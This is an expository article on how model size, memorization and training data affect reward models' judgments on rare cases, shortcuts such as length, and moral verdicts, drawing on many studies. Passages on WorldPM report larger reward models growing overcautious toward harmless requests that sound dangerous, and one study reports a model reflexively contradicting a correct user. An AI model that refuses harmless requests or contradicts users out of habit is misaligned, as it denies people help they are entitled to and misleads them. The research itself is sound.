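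*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined memorization in an ordinary image network trained on Waterbirds. On the rare pairings, accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% in testing for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. On the common pairings, training and test accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points. Switching off up to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on a rare group, but by at most about 2 points on the common groups. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable, as expected if those channels stored particular training images rather than a usable rule. The network was still getting many rare training images wrong, which suggests that memorization starts well before a model fits all its training data.

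### A thousand comparisons

An invented example shows how size and weighting interact. A value model learns from 1,000 comparisons between two pieces of advice. The longer answer is better in 900 of them, and the shorter one is better in the other 100. For example, when a father asks how to read his daughter's diary without her noticing, a blunt "don't" is better than three paragraphs of tips. In all 1,000 comparisons, the better answer is better because it shows more respect for other people's wishes. But the model has to infer from the text which answer does so, and it gets this wrong in 15% of each group.

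A large model can reach zero training error in two ways. It can learn "longer is better" and memorize the 100 exceptions, or it can learn the real reason and memorize the 150 comparisons in which it misreads the text. If every comparison takes the same capacity to memorize, the length rule requires less capacity. A small model can't memorize anything, so it learns whichever rule makes fewer errors.

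| Model and training | Length rule | Real reason | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all comparisons equal | 100 errors | 150 errors | Length |
| Small, each exception counts nine times | 900 weighted errors | 270 weighted errors | Real reason |
| Large, with or without the extra weight | 100 memorized | 150 memorized | Length |
| Large, 100 ordinary comparisons and the 100 exceptions | 100 memorized | 30 memorized | Real reason |

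Both kinds of large model score 100% on their training data. On 100 new exceptions, the model that learned length gets none right and the one that learned the real reason gets 85 right. On new comparisons with the original mix, the length model scores 90% and the other scores 85%, so an ordinary held-out test would wrongly favor the length model.

The first two rows show why the small model needs the extra weight. Without it, following length is the best way to reduce errors. The extra weight does nothing for the large model, because the loss on a memorized exception is close to zero even when multiplied by nine.

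The last row shows subsampling, in which Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with upweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger networks had lower error on both measures. So a developer who knows which cases are exceptions doesn't have to choose a small model to keep the error on them low.

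The example also depends heavily on the 15% error rate. If the model misread the real reason in only 5% of cases, it would have to memorize 50 comparisons instead of 150. That is fewer than the 100 exceptions to the length rule, so even the large model would learn the real reason from all 1,000 comparisons.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining could have this effect, since a network that already recognizes respect, or the shape of a duck, misidentifies it less often. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT. It trained them without upweighting, as one would when nobody has labeled the groups. It used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, in which a model must say whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does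 neither. A model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The worst groups made up only 56 of 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 1,483 of 205,357 sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Size made no difference for networks trained from random weights. Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

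This is consistent with the earlier finding because the training conditions differed. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse when the rare groups were upweighted, and that models of every size did poorly when they weren't. Pham and colleagues found that with pretraining, larger models can do better without upweighting. But size was still a weak substitute for group labels. Their models reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds with ordinary training, against 84.6% in earlier work that used group labels to minimize the worst group's loss directly, along with heavy regularization.

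In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights, training them for longer than usual to expose any overfitting. They balanced the labels, for example by using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which doesn't require identifying the rare groups. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the balancing method was suitable, but with an unsuitable method or none, they did no better or did worse.

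The clearest harm was on CivilComments, the closest of these tasks to moral judgment. People had labeled online comments as toxic or not, and models could use a shortcut because comments mentioning a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation are more often toxic. Upweighting the toxic comments, or sampling them more often, worked early in training, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few examples that training repeated most, and stopping early appeared to reduce it. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once models were large enough to fit every training comment. On MultiNLI, no BERT model fitted all the training pairs, and larger models did much better. Across all the datasets, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 40 points in models that hadn't fitted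 all their training data and by as much as 12 in those that had.

Larger pretrained models also help less when several shortcuts combine. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. Size correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on a general image test and at 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead about the type of car, the correlation was only 0.05. When models differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, though the larger model did better in nearly half of the comparisons.

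The amount and quality of pretraining data mattered more consistently. The amount had a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars, and models pretrained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. None of these models had any further training for the task, so memorized exceptions from a fine-tuning set can't explain the results. The results are relevant only to whether a larger pretrained model will rely on the right feature from the start.

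### Shortcuts in larger language models

The evidence on language models is thinner and does not settle whether size helps. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on data with planted shortcuts, such as an irrelevant date in one dataset's preferred answers. They put the shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the data and tested ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences. Larger models looked somewhat more robust, but the researchers call this inconclusive, and putting the shortcut in more of the data did not always reduce accuracy.

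In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts that developers had taught models by accident. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers traced similar failures in Tülu 3, an open model, to patterns in its published training data. They found misplaced habits in all seven models they tested, including ones from OpenAI and Google, so leading models still have the problem despite their scale.

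*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models of two sizes on the same preference data. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which style favors the worse answer, the 4-billion-weight model scored 41.3% and the 8-billion-weight model scored 49.8%. Both scored about 90% on the easy part. The larger model was also trained on longer texts, so size may not explain the whole gap. *DynaCF* then rewrote preferred answers to change their style but not their content, and gave less weight to pairs whose scores shifted a lot. This raised the hard-part scores to 50.0% for the smaller model and 54.4% for the larger. Like subsampling, this method reduces the benefit of following the shortcut, but it doesn't require labeling the exceptions in advance.

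### What reward models memorize

None of these language-model studies measured memorization directly. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) did so for reward models by checking how much training on each comparison changed the model's verdict on it.

They used two collections of conversations in which people rated chatbot answers. PRISM has about 57,900 comparisons from some 1,400 people in 38 countries. The first answers in each conversation came from a pool of 21 chatbots, and people rated them on a scale from 1 to 100. They also used part of Community, with about 137,000 comparisons from 770 English-speaking raters in India and the United States. Each rater picked the best of four answers written by the same chatbot.

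For each collection, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Every comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one. The counterfactual memorization of a comparison is then

(average probability of the human's choice when the comparison was in training) − (average probability when it was not).

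If the 20 models that trained on a comparison give the human's choice an average probability of 0.95 and the other five give it 0.40, the score is 0.55, which means the models had to train on that comparison to predict the choice correctly. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is only 0.02, because a general rule already covered the case.

Most comparisons had low scores. To find out what the high-scoring ones had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scores from 84 features of each answer, such as length, politeness and flattery, and from the information that came with the datasets. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in Community. These associations don't establish what caused the memorization.

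Reward models memorized preference pairs more when people preferred one answer by a wider margin, although one might expect them to memorize the hard cases and handle the obvious ones by rule. The margin was the best predictor of memorization in Community and the second best in PRISM. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the scores of an easy pair move apart. Part of the effect may therefore be growing confidence in verdicts that were already right. If a pair's score gap widens from 1 to 5, for example, the probability of the preferred answer rises from 73% to 99%, which counts as memorization. In PRISM, the training loss also included the margin, which may have contributed to the effect there but can't explain the result in Community.

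In PRISM, the best predictor was which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward models had learned which chatbots people usually prefer, apparently from their style, and had to memorize the cases where someone preferred a less popular one. In Community, where every answer came from the same chatbot, information about the rater was the second-best predictor. Models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These findings are a real counterpart to the invented source rule, which used signs of who wrote and who rated an answer.

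The models also behaved much like the large model in the 900/100 example. On unseen comparisons, they favored longer, more complex answers and compliance with the user's request. They memorized the cases in which people had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word, or a refusal. Memorizing the refusals is more worrying morally, because a preference for refusing is often what the comparison is meant to teach.

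Some of this memorization was deliberate. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen comparisons was highest after the first. Over the next two passes, accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. However, the researchers adjusted only about 2% of the model's weights, and earlier studies found that adjusting all of them leads to more memorization.

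The main experiments used a model with 1 billion weights. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure on PRISM with a 3-billion-weight model from the same family. The same kinds of features predicted memorization at both sizes. The larger model fitted its training comparisons slightly better but barely improved on unseen ones, so its memorization scores were slightly higher. This is weak evidence that extra capacity goes partly into memorizing, because the check held each comparison out of only two training runs, which makes the estimates noisier. The researchers decline to extend the result to models above 10 billion weights.

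### Rare moral cases

How this affects rare moral cases depends on how the value model was trained. Developers commonly train reward models in a single pass, without labels for kinds of dilemma. A model trained this way will probably judge rare cases badly at any size if a shortcut works for the common ones. A larger model should help only if its pretraining makes the real reason easier to recognize. The same applies to raters whose preferences are rare. *PAFO* (2026) points out that a personalized reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and recommends further training on the minority's comparisons.

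If a developer upweights the rare dilemmas and trains until the model fits all of them, a large model is more dangerous than a small one. It will give the right verdict on the diary in its training data but may still recommend a discreet look through a daughter's text messages. The developer can't detect this from accuracy on the training dilemmas, and average accuracy on new comparisons may even improve, so the developer has to hold back some rare dilemmas from training and test on those. Stopping training earlier or balancing the data should reduce the danger without losing the larger model's knowledge.

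Moral exceptions also differ in how much they have in common. If all 100 exceptions in the example concern privacy, one further rule covers them, and a model that memorizes them separately fails to learn that rule. If each has its own reason, such as a promise to a dying friend or a joke at a funeral, there may be no further rule. A large model then gets those 100 cases right by memorizing them, unlike a small one, but neither has learned how to judge a new exception.

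## How reward models of different sizes do on unseen comparisons

Several groups have trained reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons and tested them on comparisons from other sources. When one of the answers contains a mistake, the larger model is usually better at picking the other answer. Size helps less on tests of which answer people like or find harmless, and the larger model sometimes does worse.

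In an early study at the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to rank answers. Ranking worked much better and often improved faster as models grew. They also tried training models on public forum votes first, so that the models would need fewer human comparisons later. But they had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested on more of the same kind, so the study didn't show how model size affects performance on unfamiliar comparisons.

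### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues studied this question in *WorldPM*. They collected 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites mostly about programming and mathematics. Each comparison is between two answers to the same question, and the one with more upvotes minus downvotes counts as better. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on these comparisons, using the same settings and showing each comparison once. The models therefore differed almost only in size, although the larger ones had also learned more in pretraining.

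Preferences learned from votes on programming answers transferred well to judging chatbots. A model with 7 billion weights, trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site, scored 83.3% on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. The same model trained on an equally large sample from all of StackExchange scored 84.4%. Nearly all the tests in the study differed from the training data in this way, with new topics and answers from chatbots instead of forum users.

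Wang and colleagues sorted the tests into three groups. In one group, the adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but contains a planted factual error, leaves something out or drifts off topic. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size, and larger models did better.

The six objective tests have checkable answers and cover programming, mathematics, science and instruction following. The smallest model did not improve on any of them, however much data it was trained on. The middle one improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of very difficult science questions. The largest improved on all six. It evidently learned something about correctness that the smallest could not learn from the same 15 million votes.

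The subjective tests use the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, along with the ratings of trained annotators and the judgments of GPT-4. More training data did not reduce the loss on any of these tests for long, and on some the loss rose. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, which resembles the switch between rules that the description-length account predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This is a guess about a single run, but if it is right, a study that stopped at 10 million comparisons would have missed the change.

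### Larger models rely less on length

Length is the best-documented shortcut in reward models, and the forum data show how a model comes to rely on it less. Very early in training, Wang and colleagues' model was right on 82% of held-out comparisons where people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. As training went on, accuracy on the first group held steady, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons.

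The model must have learned features that work for both groups. If it had merely stopped favoring long answers, its accuracy would have fallen on the first group while rising on the second. Memorized exceptions can't explain the rise in accuracy either, because the model had never trained on these comparisons.

They also measured how closely the model's choices tracked length, using a coefficient that is 1 if the model always picks the longer answer and 0 if length is unrelated to its choices. People's choices had a positive coefficient, since longer forum answers are often more thorough. Every model favored longer answers more strongly than people did, but the difference shrank as the models and the data grew.

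This improvement can look like a failure on a subjective test. If the raters on Chatbot Arena like long answers with headings and bullet points, a model that has stopped caring about such things will disagree with them more often. Wang and colleagues therefore added a style correction. For each pair of answers, they computed

R = α × D + β × Z,

where D is the gap between the model's two scores and Z is the difference in style, measured by length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the weights α and β to fit the raters' choices on that test as well as possible, and used R in place of D to predict each choice.

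Suppose the model scores a short answer 0.4 higher than a long one, but the raters picked the long one. If the raters' preference for length adds 0.6 to the long answer's score, R is 0.2 higher for the long answer, which correctly predicts their choice. The correction accounts for the raters' taste in style separately, so the model is assessed on how it scores content.

With the correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on Chatbot Arena, though it was still slightly worse at matching GPT-4. The trained annotators' ratings hardly changed, perhaps because their guidelines had already limited the influence of style. But more training data still didn't improve results on the subjective tests, and Wang and colleagues have no firm explanation for that.

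The choice of judge had a similar effect when the reward models picked the best of 256 chatbot answers. The 72-billion-weight model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-weight one. It did clearly better on Arena Hard, a test that instructs the judging language model to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, where the judge just picks the answer people would prefer, the larger model did better only after a correction for length.

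In a second series of reward models, the larger ones also relied less on style. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on the same 26 million comparisons, four built on Qwen3 and three on Llama 3. On the easy part of RM-Bench, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, the Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights all scored between 90% and 93%. On the hard part, where style favors the worse answer, they scored 54.8%, 59.7%, 67.9% and 70.1%. The Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights scored 57.8%, 67.8% and 86.5% on the hard part.

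The smallest models do barely better than chance when style favors the worse response. They seem to have learned a rule that is largely about presentation, which counts against the idea that a small value model learns a broad, sound rule because it lacks the capacity for anything else.

### The tests closest to morality

None of these benchmarks contains moral dilemmas. Their safety sections come closest, testing whether a reward model favors refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless requests that only sound alarming, and the less harmful of two answers. *WorldPM* reports a puzzling result on these sections.

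Besides training on forum votes, Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-weight models directly on three ordinary preference datasets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback with about 100,000 and RLHFlow with about 800,000. The table gives the percent accuracy of the models without any forum training, after the style correction. Each cell lists the smaller model first.

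| Test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.55 → 70.20 | 65.64 → 72.42 | 67.97 → 79.04 |
| Chatbot Arena choices | 63.32 → 64.76 | 63.22 → 65.12 | 66.18 → 68.14 |
| RewardBench safety | 90.68 → 92.03 | 91.76 → 93.45 | 90.88 → 92.09 |
| RMB harmlessness | 72.73 → 69.42 | 69.74 → 69.57 | 62.86 → 60.47 |

A tenfold increase in size added 7 to 11 points on knowledge questions, but at most 2 on Chatbot Arena and on RewardBench's safety comparisons. On the harmlessness part of RMB, a benchmark that GPT-4 labeled and humans partly checked, the larger model did worse on two of the three datasets and about the same on the other.

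Some of this reversal may not be real. Without the style correction, the larger model is slightly ahead when trained on HelpSteer2 (68.96% against 68.41%), and behind by 0.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.1 on RLHFlow. The correction minimizes the loss, so it can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues report only one result for each combination, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. The RLHFlow gap is the only one that is sizeable both with and without the correction.

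The dataset also mattered far more than model size. Switching from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow lowered harmlessness accuracy by about 10 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger, even though RLHFlow has over a hundred times more data.

Results during forum training led Wang and colleagues to suspect excessive caution. The loss on RMB harmlessness fell for the smallest model, leveled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. On RM-Bench, the models remained good at recognizing dangerous requests but got worse late in training at judging harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about weapons in a video game. The researchers speculate that the largest model detects how an innocent answer could help someone with bad intentions.

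That explanation doesn't fit the models in the table, which had no forum training. On RM-Bench's harmless but alarming requests, the larger model did better than the smaller one with all three training datasets. With RLHFlow, its accuracy was 98.41% against 92.99%. It did worse on requests that called for a refusal, so if anything, this larger model scored compliance too highly. Its accuracy on those requests after training on RLHFlow was 96.83% against 98.59%, and without the style correction it was 88.73% against 95.77%.

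A more plausible but untested explanation is that the larger model learned more thoroughly what the training labels measured, which was mostly something other than harm. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used only the annotators' helpfulness ratings. A model that gets better at recognizing helpful answers can easily get worse at preferring a refusal. If that happened here, the larger model generalized faithfully from its training judgments, and the mistake was using those judgments to decide what is harmless.

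The results are similarly split in *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on the same 400,000 comparisons. With an ordinary linear head, the smaller model scored higher on a separate test of harmlessness (79.8% to 75.3%), while the larger scored higher on RewardBench safety (74.9% to 71.9%). But the harmlessness test has only 58 comparisons, so the gap there amounts to two or three of them. When the same language models gave their verdicts in words, the larger one scored slightly higher on both tests.

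Within both families of Skywork models, accuracy on harmlessness rose with size. On the version of the RMB test that requires picking the best of several answers, the four Qwen models scored 69.1%, 72.2%, 75.1% and 75.8% in order of size, and the three Llama models scored 73.2%, 76.2% and 82.8%. However, all seven models have at most 8 billion weights, while the reversal in *WorldPM* appeared between 7 and 72 billion.

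*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on Llama 3.1. Their 70-billion-weight model scored higher than their 8-billion-weight one at spotting factual errors (81.3% to 74.3%) and in mathematics (69.9% to 61.7%). It scored slightly lower on safety (88.4% to 89.6%), at following precise instructions, and at noticing that an answer had missed the point of the question. These were the best models from a search over training settings, so the two may differ in more than size.

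In two projects, making the reward model about ten times larger, from 7 or 8 billion weights, clearly improved its judgments of fact but did little for its judgments of harm. One reason may be that the safety comparisons are easy. Malik and colleagues were deliberately conservative about including cases where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do, which leaves mainly cases that an 8-billion-weight model already gets right. A test like this can't show whether the larger model would be better at difficult cases.

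### Where better data makes up for size

Liu and colleagues point out that their 1.7-billion-weight model averages 75.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion weights. The small model also scores higher on the full RMB benchmark (78.1% to 70.5%) and on the hard part of RM-Bench (59.7% to 54.0%).

The small model's advantage disappears on *RewardBench 2*, where it scores 65.8% on factual errors and 89.1% on safety, compared with 74.1% and 96.4% for the 70-billion-weight model. Better data allowed the small model to match people's general preferences and avoid favoring answers for their attractive formatting, but did not give it the knowledge to detect a wrong date or, apparently, to identify some harmful requests.

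The effect of data is clearest when comparing models of the same size. An earlier Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, scored 56.8% on RMB harmlessness and 49.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench. The new one scored 82.8% and 86.5%, gains of 26 and 37 points. Going from 1 to 8 billion weights on the new data raised the scores by about 10 and 29 points.

In an earlier version of their project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered comparisons, but the extra data alone did not improve on the model they had started with. Their method begins with a small set of comparisons that people check carefully. They train a reward model on similar comparisons and look for cases like the ones it gets wrong. Language models then label those cases, using the closest human-checked examples as a reference. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average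 score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

The gain from human filtering also depended on what the annotators had to work with. Filtering added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each comparison, a search engine and other tools. It would be rash to expect the same gains from checking moral judgments, because a search engine is much more useful for checking whether a medicine exists than for deciding whether the nurse should lie to her patient with dementia about the husband's death.

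The language model a reward model is built on can matter as much as its size. Skywork's Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models with 8 billion weights were trained on the same 26 million comparisons, but the Llama-based one scored 16 points higher on the hard part of RM-Bench. That is slightly more than the Qwen series gained from a thirteenfold increase in size. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model beat their 70-billion-weight ones in mathematics. They also found that one preference dataset was better for safety and another for factual errors, and that combining the two gave the best average for every base model they tried.

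A model's performance can also depend on what it learns just before it sees human preferences. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on web pages about mathematics, without any human judgments. They split each text in two and trained the model to score the real continuation above continuations taken from elsewhere. Within each family, the larger model scored higher on *RewardBench 2*. Llama scored 33.2% with 1 billion weights and 36.2% with 3 billion, while Qwen scored 46.2% with 3 billion and 57.0% with 7 billion. At 3 billion weights, Qwen scored 10 points higher than Llama, probably in part because the Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions and the Llama models had not.

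Training 3-billion-weight Llama models on human preferences raised the safety score by 8.1 points when starting from the plain language model, 22.6 points from a version that could already follow instructions, and 24.4 points from a model that had first practiced matching up halves of mathematical web pages. This practice doesn't teach a model what is harmful. It presumably helped by teaching the model to check whether a reply fits what came before, which made the human judgments easier to learn from.

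Dedicated training can also make up for a very large difference in size. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. They wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote a version of the question to suit each answer. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a chatty one. They also reworded every question twice.

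The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen picked the better of two answers 69.97% of the time. A general-purpose Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the answers but not trained as a reward model, did so 69.77% of the time. The smaller model was far more consistent, ranking all four answers in the same order for all three wordings in 57.95% of cases, compared with 16.34% for the larger model.

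Zhou and Li conclude that size is not the only obstacle, because the method of obtaining a score is also fragile. Their comparison doesn't isolate size, since the two models also differ in training and in how they give their verdicts. It doesn't test moral judgment either, as even its safety section consists of harmless questions with answers in different styles. But unstable rankings would be at least as troubling in moral dilemmas, if the wording could change which advice ranked highest.

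### Mistakes and disagreements

A larger model has learned more facts, which directly helps it on comparisons where one answer is false. No amount of knowledge can bring its score to 100% if people disagree about which answer is better.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people call the nurse's lie wrong. If a test compares the model's verdict with one randomly chosen person's, a model that always gives the majority verdict will match 60% of the time. No model can do better without information about who was asked. If a benchmark contains many such cases, models of very different quality will get similar scores.

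The loss is even harder to interpret. A model that gives the majority's view a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 on this case. One that gives it 90% is right just as often, but its loss is 0.98, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. A reward model's loss on contested questions can therefore rise as the model becomes more confident with training, even if its verdicts stay the same. This may explain some of the flat or rising loss curves in *WorldPM*, but not all of them, because accuracy on some of the safety tests also fell late in training.

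Disagreement among raters also doesn't fully explain why size helped so little on Chatbot Arena. The models in the table were right about 63% to 68% of the time, but the best of the seven Skywork models reached 77.3% on the same kind of choices with only 8 billion weights. The highest possible accuracy must be at least 77.3%, so the larger *WorldPM* models missed something about the raters that models can learn from other training data.

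Some of those choices are also mistaken. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d if a divides b and c divides d. One chatbot offered a muddled proof that it does. The other gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The rater preferred the false proof, so when the reward model scored the counterexample higher, the benchmark counted this as an error. A larger model that is better at mathematics will be marked wrong more often in cases like this.

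Researchers can check a rater's answer to a factual question and correct the label if it is wrong. Cleaning up contested judgments is riskier, because a filter may treat an uncommon opinion as a mistake. Apart from the comparisons they relabeled, Liu and colleagues kept a comparison from their largest pool only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with at least one other automatic judge. They also reversed the labels of the discarded comparisons and added them back, which they regard as correcting wrong preferences. This raised the average score again, from 85.8% to 88.6%.

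Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on forum votes and reached the opposite conclusion. They used an existing reward model to separate votes that matched its preferences from those that didn't. A new model trained on the votes that didn't match scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would have given 84.2%, nearly the same score as a model trained on the votes that did. They concluded that filtering mostly trains the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences. In their view, votes that appear contradictory reflect real human preferences, and a model should learn what those preferences have in common.

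Benchmark scores could rise under either interpretation, since the filter and the benchmark may favor the same answers. In mathematics or programming, someone can check independently whether the filter was right. For the nurse's lie, filtering out the answers of the 40 people who accept it would make the data cleaner and raise the model's score on a test with majority labels, but it would also remove the evidence that the question is contested.

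One way to keep that evidence is to record how strongly people prefer an answer. The usual label records only which answer won, so a 51-to-49 split can look the same as a unanimous verdict. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses clues to the strength of a preference, such as how far annotators agree or how quickly they answer. Because some people are slower than others, it compares response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the model to put a wider gap between the scores where the preference seems stronger. In simulations with artificial response times, this method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Those simulations used a tiny network and invented preferences, so they don't show whether larger reward models would make better use of this information.

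*RewardBench 2* comes closer to testing that with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. The 70-billion-weight model scored 88.3% on these questions and the 8-billion-weight one 76.4%, the largest gain from size in any section of the benchmark. The Skywork models also improved with size, from 34.0% to 72.9% in the Qwen series. Moral questions can also have more than one acceptable answer, although people agree less about which answers those are than about the colors of a rainbow. If a value model scored one of two decent ways to break bad news much higher than the other, it would push a chatbot toward that one for no good reason.

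## How moral verdicts change with model size on new and reworded dilemmas

The benchmarks for reward models contain almost no dilemmas, but researchers have asked models of different sizes for moral verdicts directly. They have measured agreement, which is how closely a model's verdicts match people's, and stability, which is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter. The usual measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Larger models usually agree more with people, but whether they are also more stable depends on the edit and the model family.

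### Classifiers trained on moral judgments

Hendrycks and colleagues made an early comparison by fine-tuning four pretrained language models on the ETHICS collection and testing each on two sets of new examples. The Test set resembles the training data, and the Hard Test set consists of the examples that were hardest for two small models. The table shows each model's approximate parameter count and its average accuracy over the five ETHICS tasks.

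| Model | Weights | Test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 71.0% | 47.9% |
| Random guessing | – | 24.2% | 24.2% |

The scoring makes the differences between models look larger than they are. In three of the five tasks, a model gets credit only if it judges every example in a group of four or five similar ones correctly. On the task about duties, which uses groups of four, BERT-base scores roughly 39% and RoBERTa-large roughly 60%. If errors were independent, those scores would correspond to judging 79% and 88% of single examples correctly.

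BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 4.5 points higher on the Test set and 3.7 points higher on the Hard Test set. RoBERTa-large, which differs from BERT-large mainly in its much larger pretraining data, outscored it by 11.9 and 16.4 points. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, has fewer parameters than BERT-large because its layers share the same weights. It does more computation than its parameter count suggests, but parameter count still doesn't explain this ranking.

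Hendrycks and colleagues also tested GPT-3 at four sizes, from 2.7 to 175 billion weights. They put at most a few dozen examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Its average score rose slowly with size. The largest version scored 39.3% on the Test set, well below BERT-base, but 32.3% on the Hard Test set, above BERT-large.

### A hard test that favors some models

The way the researchers chose the Hard Test examples probably explains part of this reversal. They trained two small models, distil-BERT and distil-RoBERTa, on 80% of the candidate examples, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits. They then used the examples with the highest average loss as the Hard Test set. This procedure, called adversarial filtering, removes examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, such as a single word that gives away the answer. But it also selects the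 examples that these two models get wrong.

Suppose a filter model gets 200 of 1,000 examples wrong, and those 200 become the hard test. Two other models are equally accurate overall, each getting 800 of the 1,000 right. One is closely related to the filter model and shares 120 of its errors, so it scores 40% on the hard test. The other shares only 40, the number expected by chance, so it scores 80%.

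The filter included Distil-BERT, a compressed version of BERT, which puts the BERT models at a disadvantage. BERT-base scored below chance (about 50%) on two Hard Test tasks, with 44.9% on judging which situation is more pleasant and 48.7% on commonsense morality. The filter included no model so closely related to ALBERT or GPT-3, so the drop from Test to Hard Test is a poor measure of how well each model handles unfamiliar cases. RoBERTa-large's lead over BERT-large is harder to attribute to the filter, which also included a compressed RoBERTa.

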